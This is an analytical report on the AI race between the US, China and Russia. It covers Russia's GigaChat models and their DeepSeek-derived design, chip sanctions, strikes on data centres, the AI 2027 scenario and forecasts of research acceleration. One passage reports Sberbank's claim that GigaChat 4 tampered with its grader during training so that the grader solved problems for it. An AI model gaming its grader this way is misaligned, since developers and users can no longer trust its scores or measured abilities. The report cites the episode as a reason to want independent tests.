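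The outlook after 2030 is much less certain. Stacking layers of circuits would let Huawei fit more transistors into the same area without ASML's best machines. The company began with phone chips in 2026 and intends to stack its AI chips from 2030. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because they run hotter and are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of a factory's phone chips work, about half of its two-layer stacks will work. At the same defect density, only about 1% of two-layer stacks of the largest AI chips would work. Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced circuits in 2028, so stacking alone is unlikely to close the gap. A Chinese version of ASML's machines could do more, but Epoch doesn't expect one to have much effect before 2030.

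Equal access to chips would remove China's handicap without putting it ahead. To take the lead, China would need to deploy more compute than the United States or use it better. It could conceivably do so in the 2030s, since it has plenty of electricity and engineers, but copying would contribute little. But the American lead in chips may matter most before then. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, and Epoch expects this to speed up the leaders' work considerably within the next few years. If it does, the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in chips stays the same.

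## Russia as a test of what a distant follower can do

Vladimir Putin said on 1 September 2017 that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as quoted by Duo:Uno (2025), a pseudonymous team of television writers. In November 2025 Russia ranked 28th of 36 countries on Stanford University's index of national AI strength. Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* reports that the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of the voting site Arena, behind old versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

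Digi24's *De la primul om în spațiu la regres tehnologic* notes that Stanford's index placed Luxembourg, Belgium and Ireland above Russia. The index includes investment and talent, so it is a better guide to a country's AI industry than to its best model. More recently, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, a Russian model released in March 2026, scored 0.712 on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark, where it ranks 22nd. The preliminary version scored only 0.683, but its developers announced that it had taken first place, so other models seem to have improved faster.

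Herman Gref runs Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the owner of GigaChat. In September 2026 he said that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones, which were half a year behind American ones. He blamed a shortage of computing power and expected the lag to last, the newspaper Kommersant reported. Yury Podorozhnyy, a Russian technology executive who emigrated in 2022, told the Wall Street Journal that Russia was "years behind".

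### GigaChat and DeepSeek's design

Sberbank's main domestic rival is Yandex, often called Russia's Google, which makes YandexGPT and the Alice AI models. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by Sberbank's developers, criticizes Yandex for disclosing little about how it trains its models. Sberbank publishes the weights of its flagship models, so outsiders can examine them.

GigaChat 3 Ultra, from November 2025, has 702 billion weights and uses 36 billion of them for each token, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for DeepSeek V3, from December 2024. GigaChat's configuration file, which tells other software how to run the model, gives the model type as "deepseek_v3". Duo:Uno accused Sberbank of relabelling DeepSeek's weights, in a post that the forum LessWrong rejected for relying too heavily on AI. Sberbank's developers say in Salute Developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* that the model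 was "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch. Valentin Mamedov, who leads the pretraining team, said they had based the model on DeepSeek's architecture but had not used its weights.

The configuration file shows that GigaChat and DeepSeek share a design, but not where GigaChat's weights came from. GigaChat has 64 layers to DeepSeek's 61, half as many attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another), and a different vocabulary, so DeepSeek's weights would not fit it without a lot of reworking and further training. Duo:Uno thought Sberbank had adapted DeepSeek's weights this way, because the roughly 1,700 older Nvidia chips Sberbank had disclosed would have needed years to train such a model from scratch.

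Sberbank evidently has better chips than those, since it ran the MERA test on 32 H100s and trained its next flagship, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, using 8-bit arithmetic that the older chips don't support. The accusation about weights is therefore unproven, but both companies' weights are public, so anyone with enough expertise can investigate it. Borrowing the design saved Sberbank research, and borrowing the weights would also have saved it most of the cost of training. DeepSeek's licence allows both, provided the borrower keeps the copyright notice.

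Sberbank's own tests show how GigaChat compares with older Chinese models. The two rows use different tests, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| GigaChat model | Average score | DeepSeek model | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 Ultra (March 2026) | 66.6 | V3-0324 (March 2025) | 64.8 |
| 3.5 Ultra (July 2026) | 60.1 | V3.2 (December 2025) | 61.0 |

The first row averages the 11 tests for which Sberbank's page *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* lists scores for both models. The average Sberbank lists for GigaChat is one point higher. By these figures, GigaChat was about a year behind DeepSeek in March and seven months behind in July, which is close to Gref's estimate. DeepSeek V3.2 was about six months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, so GigaChat 3.5 was probably at least a year behind the best American models.

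The GigaChat models also have weaknesses that the averages don't show. GigaChat 3.5 completed 13% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents at a computer's command line, compared with 29% for V3.2. GigaChat 3.1 solved a third of its AIME competition problems. DeepSeek's R1 had solved 80% of one year's AIME problems 14 months earlier, though R1, unlike GigaChat 3.1, reasons at length before answering.

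### The claim of parity

Sberbank announced GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. According to its press release, which Business Standard published as *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat 4* (2026), the model "competes on equal footing" with leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash. It scored 86 in Russian conversation, against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 73 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and tied with V4.1 Flash at 87 on general tasks. In programming it beat Qwen, GLM and the French Mistral Large 4, but the release does not list DeepSeek among the models it beat.

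All these scores are Sberbank's own, and the announcement included no outside test and did not name the benchmarks. The comparison also left out every closed American model and Moonshot's Kimi models, the strongest Chinese ones on some rankings. At the launch, Gref claimed only that GigaChat was approaching DeepSeek, according to Glavcom's summary of a New York Times report. Gazeta.Ru's *В Сбере заявили о равенстве GigaChat MAX и DeepSeek* (2025) reported that a Sberbank vice-president had already said in February 2025 that an earlier GigaChat was as good as DeepSeek at tasks in Russian, while conceding that DeepSeek could do well on questions that needed serious thought.

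Sberbank says that GigaChat 4 tampered with its grader during training, so that the grader solved mathematics problems for the model instead of checking its answers. Sberbank lists this among the model's achievements, which is another reason to want outside tests. Other people can run them because the weights are public.

### Chips, money, people and drones

The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia in 2022, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan soon followed. The Wall Street Journal's analysis of trade data, reprinted in Hindustan Times, found that Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of these imports, up from 22% in 2021. Middlemen can still get Nvidia's chips, but Podorozhnyy said the crucial problem was buying them at scale. Russian chipmakers aim to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, while American chipmakers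 are moving to two nanometres.

Yandex's three supercomputers give an idea of Russia's computing power. All use the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. They ranked 19th, 36th and 40th in the world in November 2021, but had fallen to 101st, 134th and 161st by June 2026, according to the technology site CNews. Yandex said in 2021 that the largest has 199 servers. With the usual eight chips per server, the three machines would have roughly 3,700 A100s, about as much computing power for AI as 1,200 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger alone has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, Yandex's machines would together take about 100 days to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training R1. That would be enough for a model of early 2025, but frontier models now need far more.

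Ukraine has made the shortage harder to fix. Between 8 and 18 October 2026 its drones hit three Yandex data centres, as well as one belonging to Sberbank and one that serves the social network VKontakte, according to Siasat Daily's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres disrupt key services*. The Yandex sites included the two that housed its supercomputers. Mikhail Klimarev, an internet-freedom activist, doubted that any equipment had survived, because soot ruins electronics. Yandex later said the supercomputers were undamaged and that it was installing them elsewhere, but gave no date for restarting them. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Putin has approved a plan for data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, far from the front, where old mines could shelter them.

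China could sell Russia chips, but it has too few itself. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, discussed a purchase during Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Dnes.bg reported. Sberbank wants Huawei's Ascend 950, but Xataka reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have placed large orders and are ahead of it in the queue, and that the chips are better suited to running models than to training them.

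Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The Russian figure understates the country's spending, because Sberbank and Yandex pay for their own research. But Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor, told The New York Times that a serious competitor would cost billions or even tens of billions of dollars, which Russian companies don't have. The war has also driven away staff. Officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. Anna Fedosova, who founded an AI company in Prague after working in Russia, guesses that 70 to 80% of the most talented AI workers have left. Russian students still regularly win the main international programming contest for universities, so the country continues to produce talent.

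### The law on Russian models and data

In July 2026 Putin signed Russia's first law on AI. It covers models with at least a billion weights and creates two categories, according to the news agency Tatar-Inform. A "sovereign" model is entirely Russian work and runs in Russian data centres. A "national" model also comes from a Russian company but may include open foreign components, so a Russian adaptation of Qwen might qualify. Developers in both categories can get state support and may train on data from federal and regional government systems. The government will set the rules for access to this data together with the security authorities, according to the Pskov news site PLN. The government may also decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed, the broadcaster RTVI reported.

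From March 2027, a companion law will let developers train these models on copyrighted works without infringing copyright, according to the state news agency Sputnik. Under a separate 2024 law, the digital ministry can require companies to hand over anonymised personal data for a state pool. This data may help with public services or advertising, but it is unlikely to improve a model's mathematics or programming much, for the same reason that China's consumer data has not.

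Some officials wanted stricter rules. Rosneft, the state oil company, objected that requiring Russian companies to develop and train all models themselves was technically unworkable, because the country lacked both the computing infrastructure and enough relevant data in Russian, according to ČT24. The category of national models partly addresses that objection.

Sberbank's figures suggest that Rosneft was right about the data. *GigaChat Family* reports that the web text for an early open GigaChat came to 4.4 trillion tokens, 64% of it English and only 26% Russian. Keeping only the Russian part would leave about 1.2 trillion tokens. The part of a model's error that comes from limited data would then be roughly 45 to 63% larger, according to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and the published estimates of β. A developer could make up some of the loss by repeating the Russian text a few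 times, but much of the world's science and code would still be missing.

Sberbank has instead turned to synthetic text, meaning text written by AI models. GigaChat 3's training data included about 5.5 trillion tokens of it, nearly five times the amount of Russian web text in the earlier collection. GigaChat 3's page doesn't list the models that wrote the synthetic text. If some were Chinese or American, GigaChat 3 was partly distilled from them.

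Putin says he wants Russian models for political reasons. At a conference in November 2026, he warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. One of GigaChat's developers told The New York Times that the security services check that its answers respect "traditional values". The chatbot refuses to give specific examples of opponents' criticism of Putin. Training on mostly English text presumably makes such control harder.

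### What copied knowledge has done for Russia

Russia can download any open-weight model, and its intelligence services are among the world's most capable. Its developers are well behind, but less far behind than you would expect from their chips alone. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, a thousand times as much compute as Yandex's three supercomputers. By the rule of 3.25 months for each doubling of compute, a thousandfold gap means a lag of 32 months, but Gref's estimates add up to a lag of about 12 months.

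Copying may explain much of the difference, especially the use of DeepSeek's published design and synthetic text. But the rule was derived from a much smaller gap and may not hold for one this large. Gref also has an interest in giving a small number, and Yandex and Sberbank must have more chips than those three machines contain. Even with ten times as many chips, the rule would predict a lag of nearly 22 months.

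Russian users can close most of the gap immediately by running foreign models. A company with suitable hardware can install GLM-5.3 instead of waiting for GigaChat to reach the same level. According to Kommersant, customers of Russia's main cloud services increased their use of foreign models several times over in 2026, mostly Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. These companies get nearly the full ability of the models, but using them doesn't give Russia the means to train the next model itself.

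Russia is only one case, however, and it lacks chips, money and staff in the middle of a war. So nobody can tell from its record which shortage matters most, or whether a peaceful country with as few chips would do better. Mistral, which can buy Nvidia's chips freely, is a rough comparison. In Sberbank's tests, Mistral's latest model matched GigaChat 4 on agent tasks but did worse in programming. If those results hold up, access to chips is not enough to put a developer at the frontier.

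Russia's record is also weak evidence about theft, because no theft of frontier weights, by Russia or anyone else, had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. It mainly shows what a follower can do with material that others give away.

### China, theft and the battlefield

Russia's easiest way to improve is to keep following China. In early 2025 Putin told the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research, and each strong model that a Chinese company publishes gives Russia a better one to use. But Russia would stay behind China, and its progress would slow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. Some Russians are uneasy about this dependence. In November Putin said the country must not again find itself where "someone presses a button for us, and everything stops working altogether", according to Mint. Nobody can switch off downloaded weights, but they soon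 fall behind newer models.

Stolen American weights would help Russia more than China, because China is closer to the frontier. Russia could use them on a small scale. Sberbank ran GigaChat on 32 H100s, which together have about 2.6 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. An intelligence service could run a stolen model of that size for its own hackers and analysts. Offering it to millions of people, or running thousands of copies as AI researchers, would take far more chips than Russia is known to have.

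Renting compute abroad could help too. Russian companies are discussing with the government whether to build data centres in countries that Moscow considers friendly, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Data centres there would also be out of reach of Ukrainian drones, but their owners would still need to find chips for them.

Military uses depend much less on the frontier. A drone that has to recognise a tank needs a small model, a cheap chip and plenty of footage. Nearly five years of war must have given Russia footage similar to the images Ukraine now shares with its allies. According to Xataka, Russia fits Shahed attack drones with Nvidia's Jetson, a miniature computer for running AI, so sanctions have not kept American chips out of its weapons.

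## Forecasts and scenarios of who arrives first and how close together

Forecasters have published many dates for the arrival of very capable AI, but much less about who will build it first. The best-known attempt to predict the winner is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, stays ahead of a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, while AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered the story as their best guess, drawing on trends, comments from experts and about 25 tabletop exercises.

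### A scenario in which China steals the weights and still trails

In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader then begins to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share their methods, datasets and chips, and more than 80% of new chips go to one site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China still falls behind on algorithms, because OpenBrain's models already speed up its algorithm research by 50% and DeepCent's weaker models help less. China's spies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would then tighten its security. They have to decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that may be harder to steal.

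In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, a fictional US company. Using an insider's credentials, Chinese spies copy about 4% of the model's weights file from each of some 25 servers in less than two hours. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails. Its spies do get algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use to a country without a notable AGI project.

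By August DeepCent has Agent-2 working but is advancing at only about half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. DeepCent is two months behind, which is a large gap because AI multiplies OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress by 10 in June and by 25 in August. At those rates, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in two months as it would in 20 to 50 months without AI.

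The shortage of chips is the best-supported part of this story, because China has received only about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022. The nationalisation hasn't happened, and Beijing in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 instead of gathering every chip it could. Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights by the end of 2025. The story also puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of every other company, but in spring 2026 four American companies were within about three and a half months of one another.

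### How the dates have moved

When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. They postponed their dates at the end of 2025. Kokotajlo said his own forecast was now "around 2030", and the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

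AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

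The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was a report suggesting that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4%.

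The group's simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May, so one added data point can change the forecast noticeably. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

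The update focused more on when advanced AI would arrive than on who would build it first. Its only forecast about China was that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, if an American company soon trained a superhuman AI researcher. An early date favours the United States because its advantage in chips will still be large in 2027.

### Evidence that one developer could pull away

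A leader could widen its lead if its AI speeds up its research, it has more chips than its rivals to run that AI on, and it keeps its best models to itself. Most of the evidence for the first condition comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

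They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and its view that the true overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. These figures are consistent with the forecasters' 1.7, since if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

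This acceleration came from unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. Employees who used the best one said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the pace of progress might only double, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

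thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a different story, in which Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Only the unreleased models rule this out. A rival that watches public releases could therefore miss the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. If so, the redacted evidence is valuable proprietary data, and a spy might learn more from it than from many of Claude's answers. Because of the redactions, readers also have to rely on the judgement of METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

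Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, had considered more ordinary explanations after Mythos. His *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might have caught up, or that it had made an unusually large training run it could not keep repeating. METR's finding on compute counts against the training-run explanation. Catching up would explain a single jump better than it would explain a year of faster progress.

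Evidence from outside Anthropic points the same way but is harder to turn into a rate. METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

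AI agents look less advanced when measured on real research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. These results suggest a horizon of about three hours, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that gap equals about 11 months of progress, although the two sets of tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

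Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the gap between test results and real work is growing. He found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the 2027 scenario implied. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat test scores as a measure of how well AI can do a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence against an acceleration, since the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still doubled in seven months.

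Judgement may be harder to automate than running experiments. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI can run experiments but not choose good ones, a leader gets faster for a while and then has to wait for its human researchers.

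### How large a jump could be

If AI eventually does all the research, progress might speed up even without more chips. Let *R* be the total research effort so far, and suppose that the efficiency of AI software grows as *R*^*r*. If better software means proportionally more research per month, each doubling of *R* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and at *r* = 0.5, each takes about 40% longer than the last.

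Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used this kind of model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. These are informed guesses, because *r* is uncertain and could be below 1.

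Three years of progress at the frontier's usual pace is 42 ECI points. If a leader gained that much in a year, it would be about 25 points ahead of a rival that reached the same starting point seven months later, compared with about eight points now. The rival could then begin its own intelligence explosion, but a slower one if it had fewer chips.

### Evidence that several developers would arrive close together

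Anthropic isn't the only company whose AI speeds up its research. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was already speeding up training and releases, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Executives have an incentive to sound confident, but OpenAI's figures on research tasks give its claim some support.

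Earlier accelerations spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Several rivals had reasoning models of their own within months of OpenAI's o1. A method that gives one company's AI better research judgement would probably spread too, through hiring or replication, unless the company used it to get far ahead before anyone left or published the method.

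Limits on experiments would also slow a runaway leader. *AI 2027* illustrates this, even though it predicts fast progress. In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain runs enough AI to equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Even when AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is only about five times as fast, because half of it used to come from extra compute, which is still added at the normal rate.

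This argument works better for companies with similar numbers of chips. If experiments are the bottleneck and they need chips, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic should stay fairly close while developers with a tenth of their compute fall further behind. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

Publishing a model's weights could bring others to its level almost at once. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines that Zhipu trains GLM 6, a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos, and puts its weights online within hours of announcing it. Anyone with suitable hardware would then have that ability. Theft could let a single state catch up just as quickly. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that a stolen superhuman researcher would erase the American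 lead at the worst possible moment. That could be true on the day of the theft, but the side with more chips would then pull ahead again, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

Anthropic has promised specific steps to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. It warned in its share prospectus in the autumn that it might "imminently" reach that threshold, according to thezvi in *AI #193*. The weights are therefore becoming more valuable to steal, which increases the need to protect them, and a delay of even a few months could matter.

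The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sorts its scenarios by how fast AI improves and by how few developers control the most advanced systems. The two need not go together, since fast progress could leave either one company far ahead or three American companies within weeks of one another and everyone else a year behind.

### What governments could change

A Chinese national project to pool companies' chips would improve China's position only while US chips remain divided among companies, because the United States has more of them. In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House prepares a plan to take data centres from trailing US companies and give them to the leader, OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, against 10% for China's DeepCent. At 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of compute, OpenBrain's lead would grow from about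 three months to seven and a half.

A slowdown by the leader looks like a better opportunity for China. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, cited a lead of six to nine months as a reason not to slow down at all, saying "every month counts". When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

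If American AI developers slow down, their lead over China might shrink less than some people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. They benefit from distillation, methods that American companies have already proved, and training tasks that become cheaper after a few months. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind now but would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Counting unreleased models adds about two months to the current gap. A US slowdown would give Chinese developers less to follow, so they would slow down too.

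The effect depends on the kind of slowdown. Limiting American compute would shrink the lead, but by the same rule, halving that compute would shrink it by only a little over three months. If companies instead kept developing models at full speed but waited six more months to release them, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. The true gap might then stay the same or grow, although it would look smaller in a comparison of released models.

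ChinaTalk is probably right that a slowdown would not necessarily give China the lead, but the estimate depends on how fast Chinese companies would advance alone, which nobody has observed. China would eventually overtake a leader that stopped permanently.

The measures under discussion are modest by comparison. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which, if kept up throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would add only two or three days of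 delay, because other research would continue.

All these delays are shorter than the Chinese lag. But Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause research and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. He wants it to resume only if negotiations fail, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

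Sabotage by rivals could hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states would disrupt a rival's project to build AI that could dominate them, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers. They suggested making it more stable by agreeing on how responses would escalate and building data centres far from cities. They also warned that an American national project would be easy to see and would invite attack.

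If the threat worked, it would narrow the gap by stopping the leader, without improving the follower. But a state has to know when to attack. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, and a foreign intelligence service would usually see less. If the acceleration is gradual, there is also no obvious point at which to attack. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because a missile launch is hard to mistake for routine activity.

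Sabotage may also fail to stop a rival, or it may escalate the conflict. A cyberattack can interrupt training, but the researchers would still have their knowledge and copies of the weights. In the scenario, American hackers do no serious damage to DeepCent because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Bombing a data centre would do more damage, but could start a war between nuclear powers. Chinese hawks in the scenario want to move against Taiwan, which makes over 80% of American AI chips, so the attacks could spread beyond data centres.

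### Probabilities and past predictions

Explicit probabilities mostly concern speed. The table sets them beside the nearest thing to a public forecast of a Chinese lead, a prediction in the 2025 edition of an annual industry survey, described in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | A software explosion packs over three years of progress into less than one | about 60% |
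| State of AI Report | 2025 | A Chinese lab "overtakes the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard" | none given |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028 | 35 to 65% |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | under 50% |

The prediction about Chinese models required one to take first place for broad ability on a ranking such as Arena or Artificial Analysis and keep it through routine updates, so Kimi K3's first place for building web pages would not count. No Chinese model had done this by mid-2026, and in November the best one was well behind on Artificial Analysis. Heim's prediction of parity failed too, and the trend lines that showed Moonshot passing Anthropic in February 2027 look unlikely to hold.

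Forecasts of speed have erred in both directions. In a scenario written in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, published by Astral Codex Ten, said the scenario could pass for a somewhat garbled history of the following years, though Kokotajlo and his later co-authors acknowledge that it got many things wrong. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a data shortage limited progress by 2026 and American investment stalled, but neither has happened. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026.

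The record is small and uneven, but the predictions about China have all been too favourable to it, while several recent ones about AI's effect on research were too low. Kokotajlo's group has changed direction twice since publishing its scenario, so its November dates should carry wide margins of error. A bet on which country reaches general capabilities first would also be hard to settle, because the company that built the winning model might keep it internal for months before releasing it or giving outsiders access.
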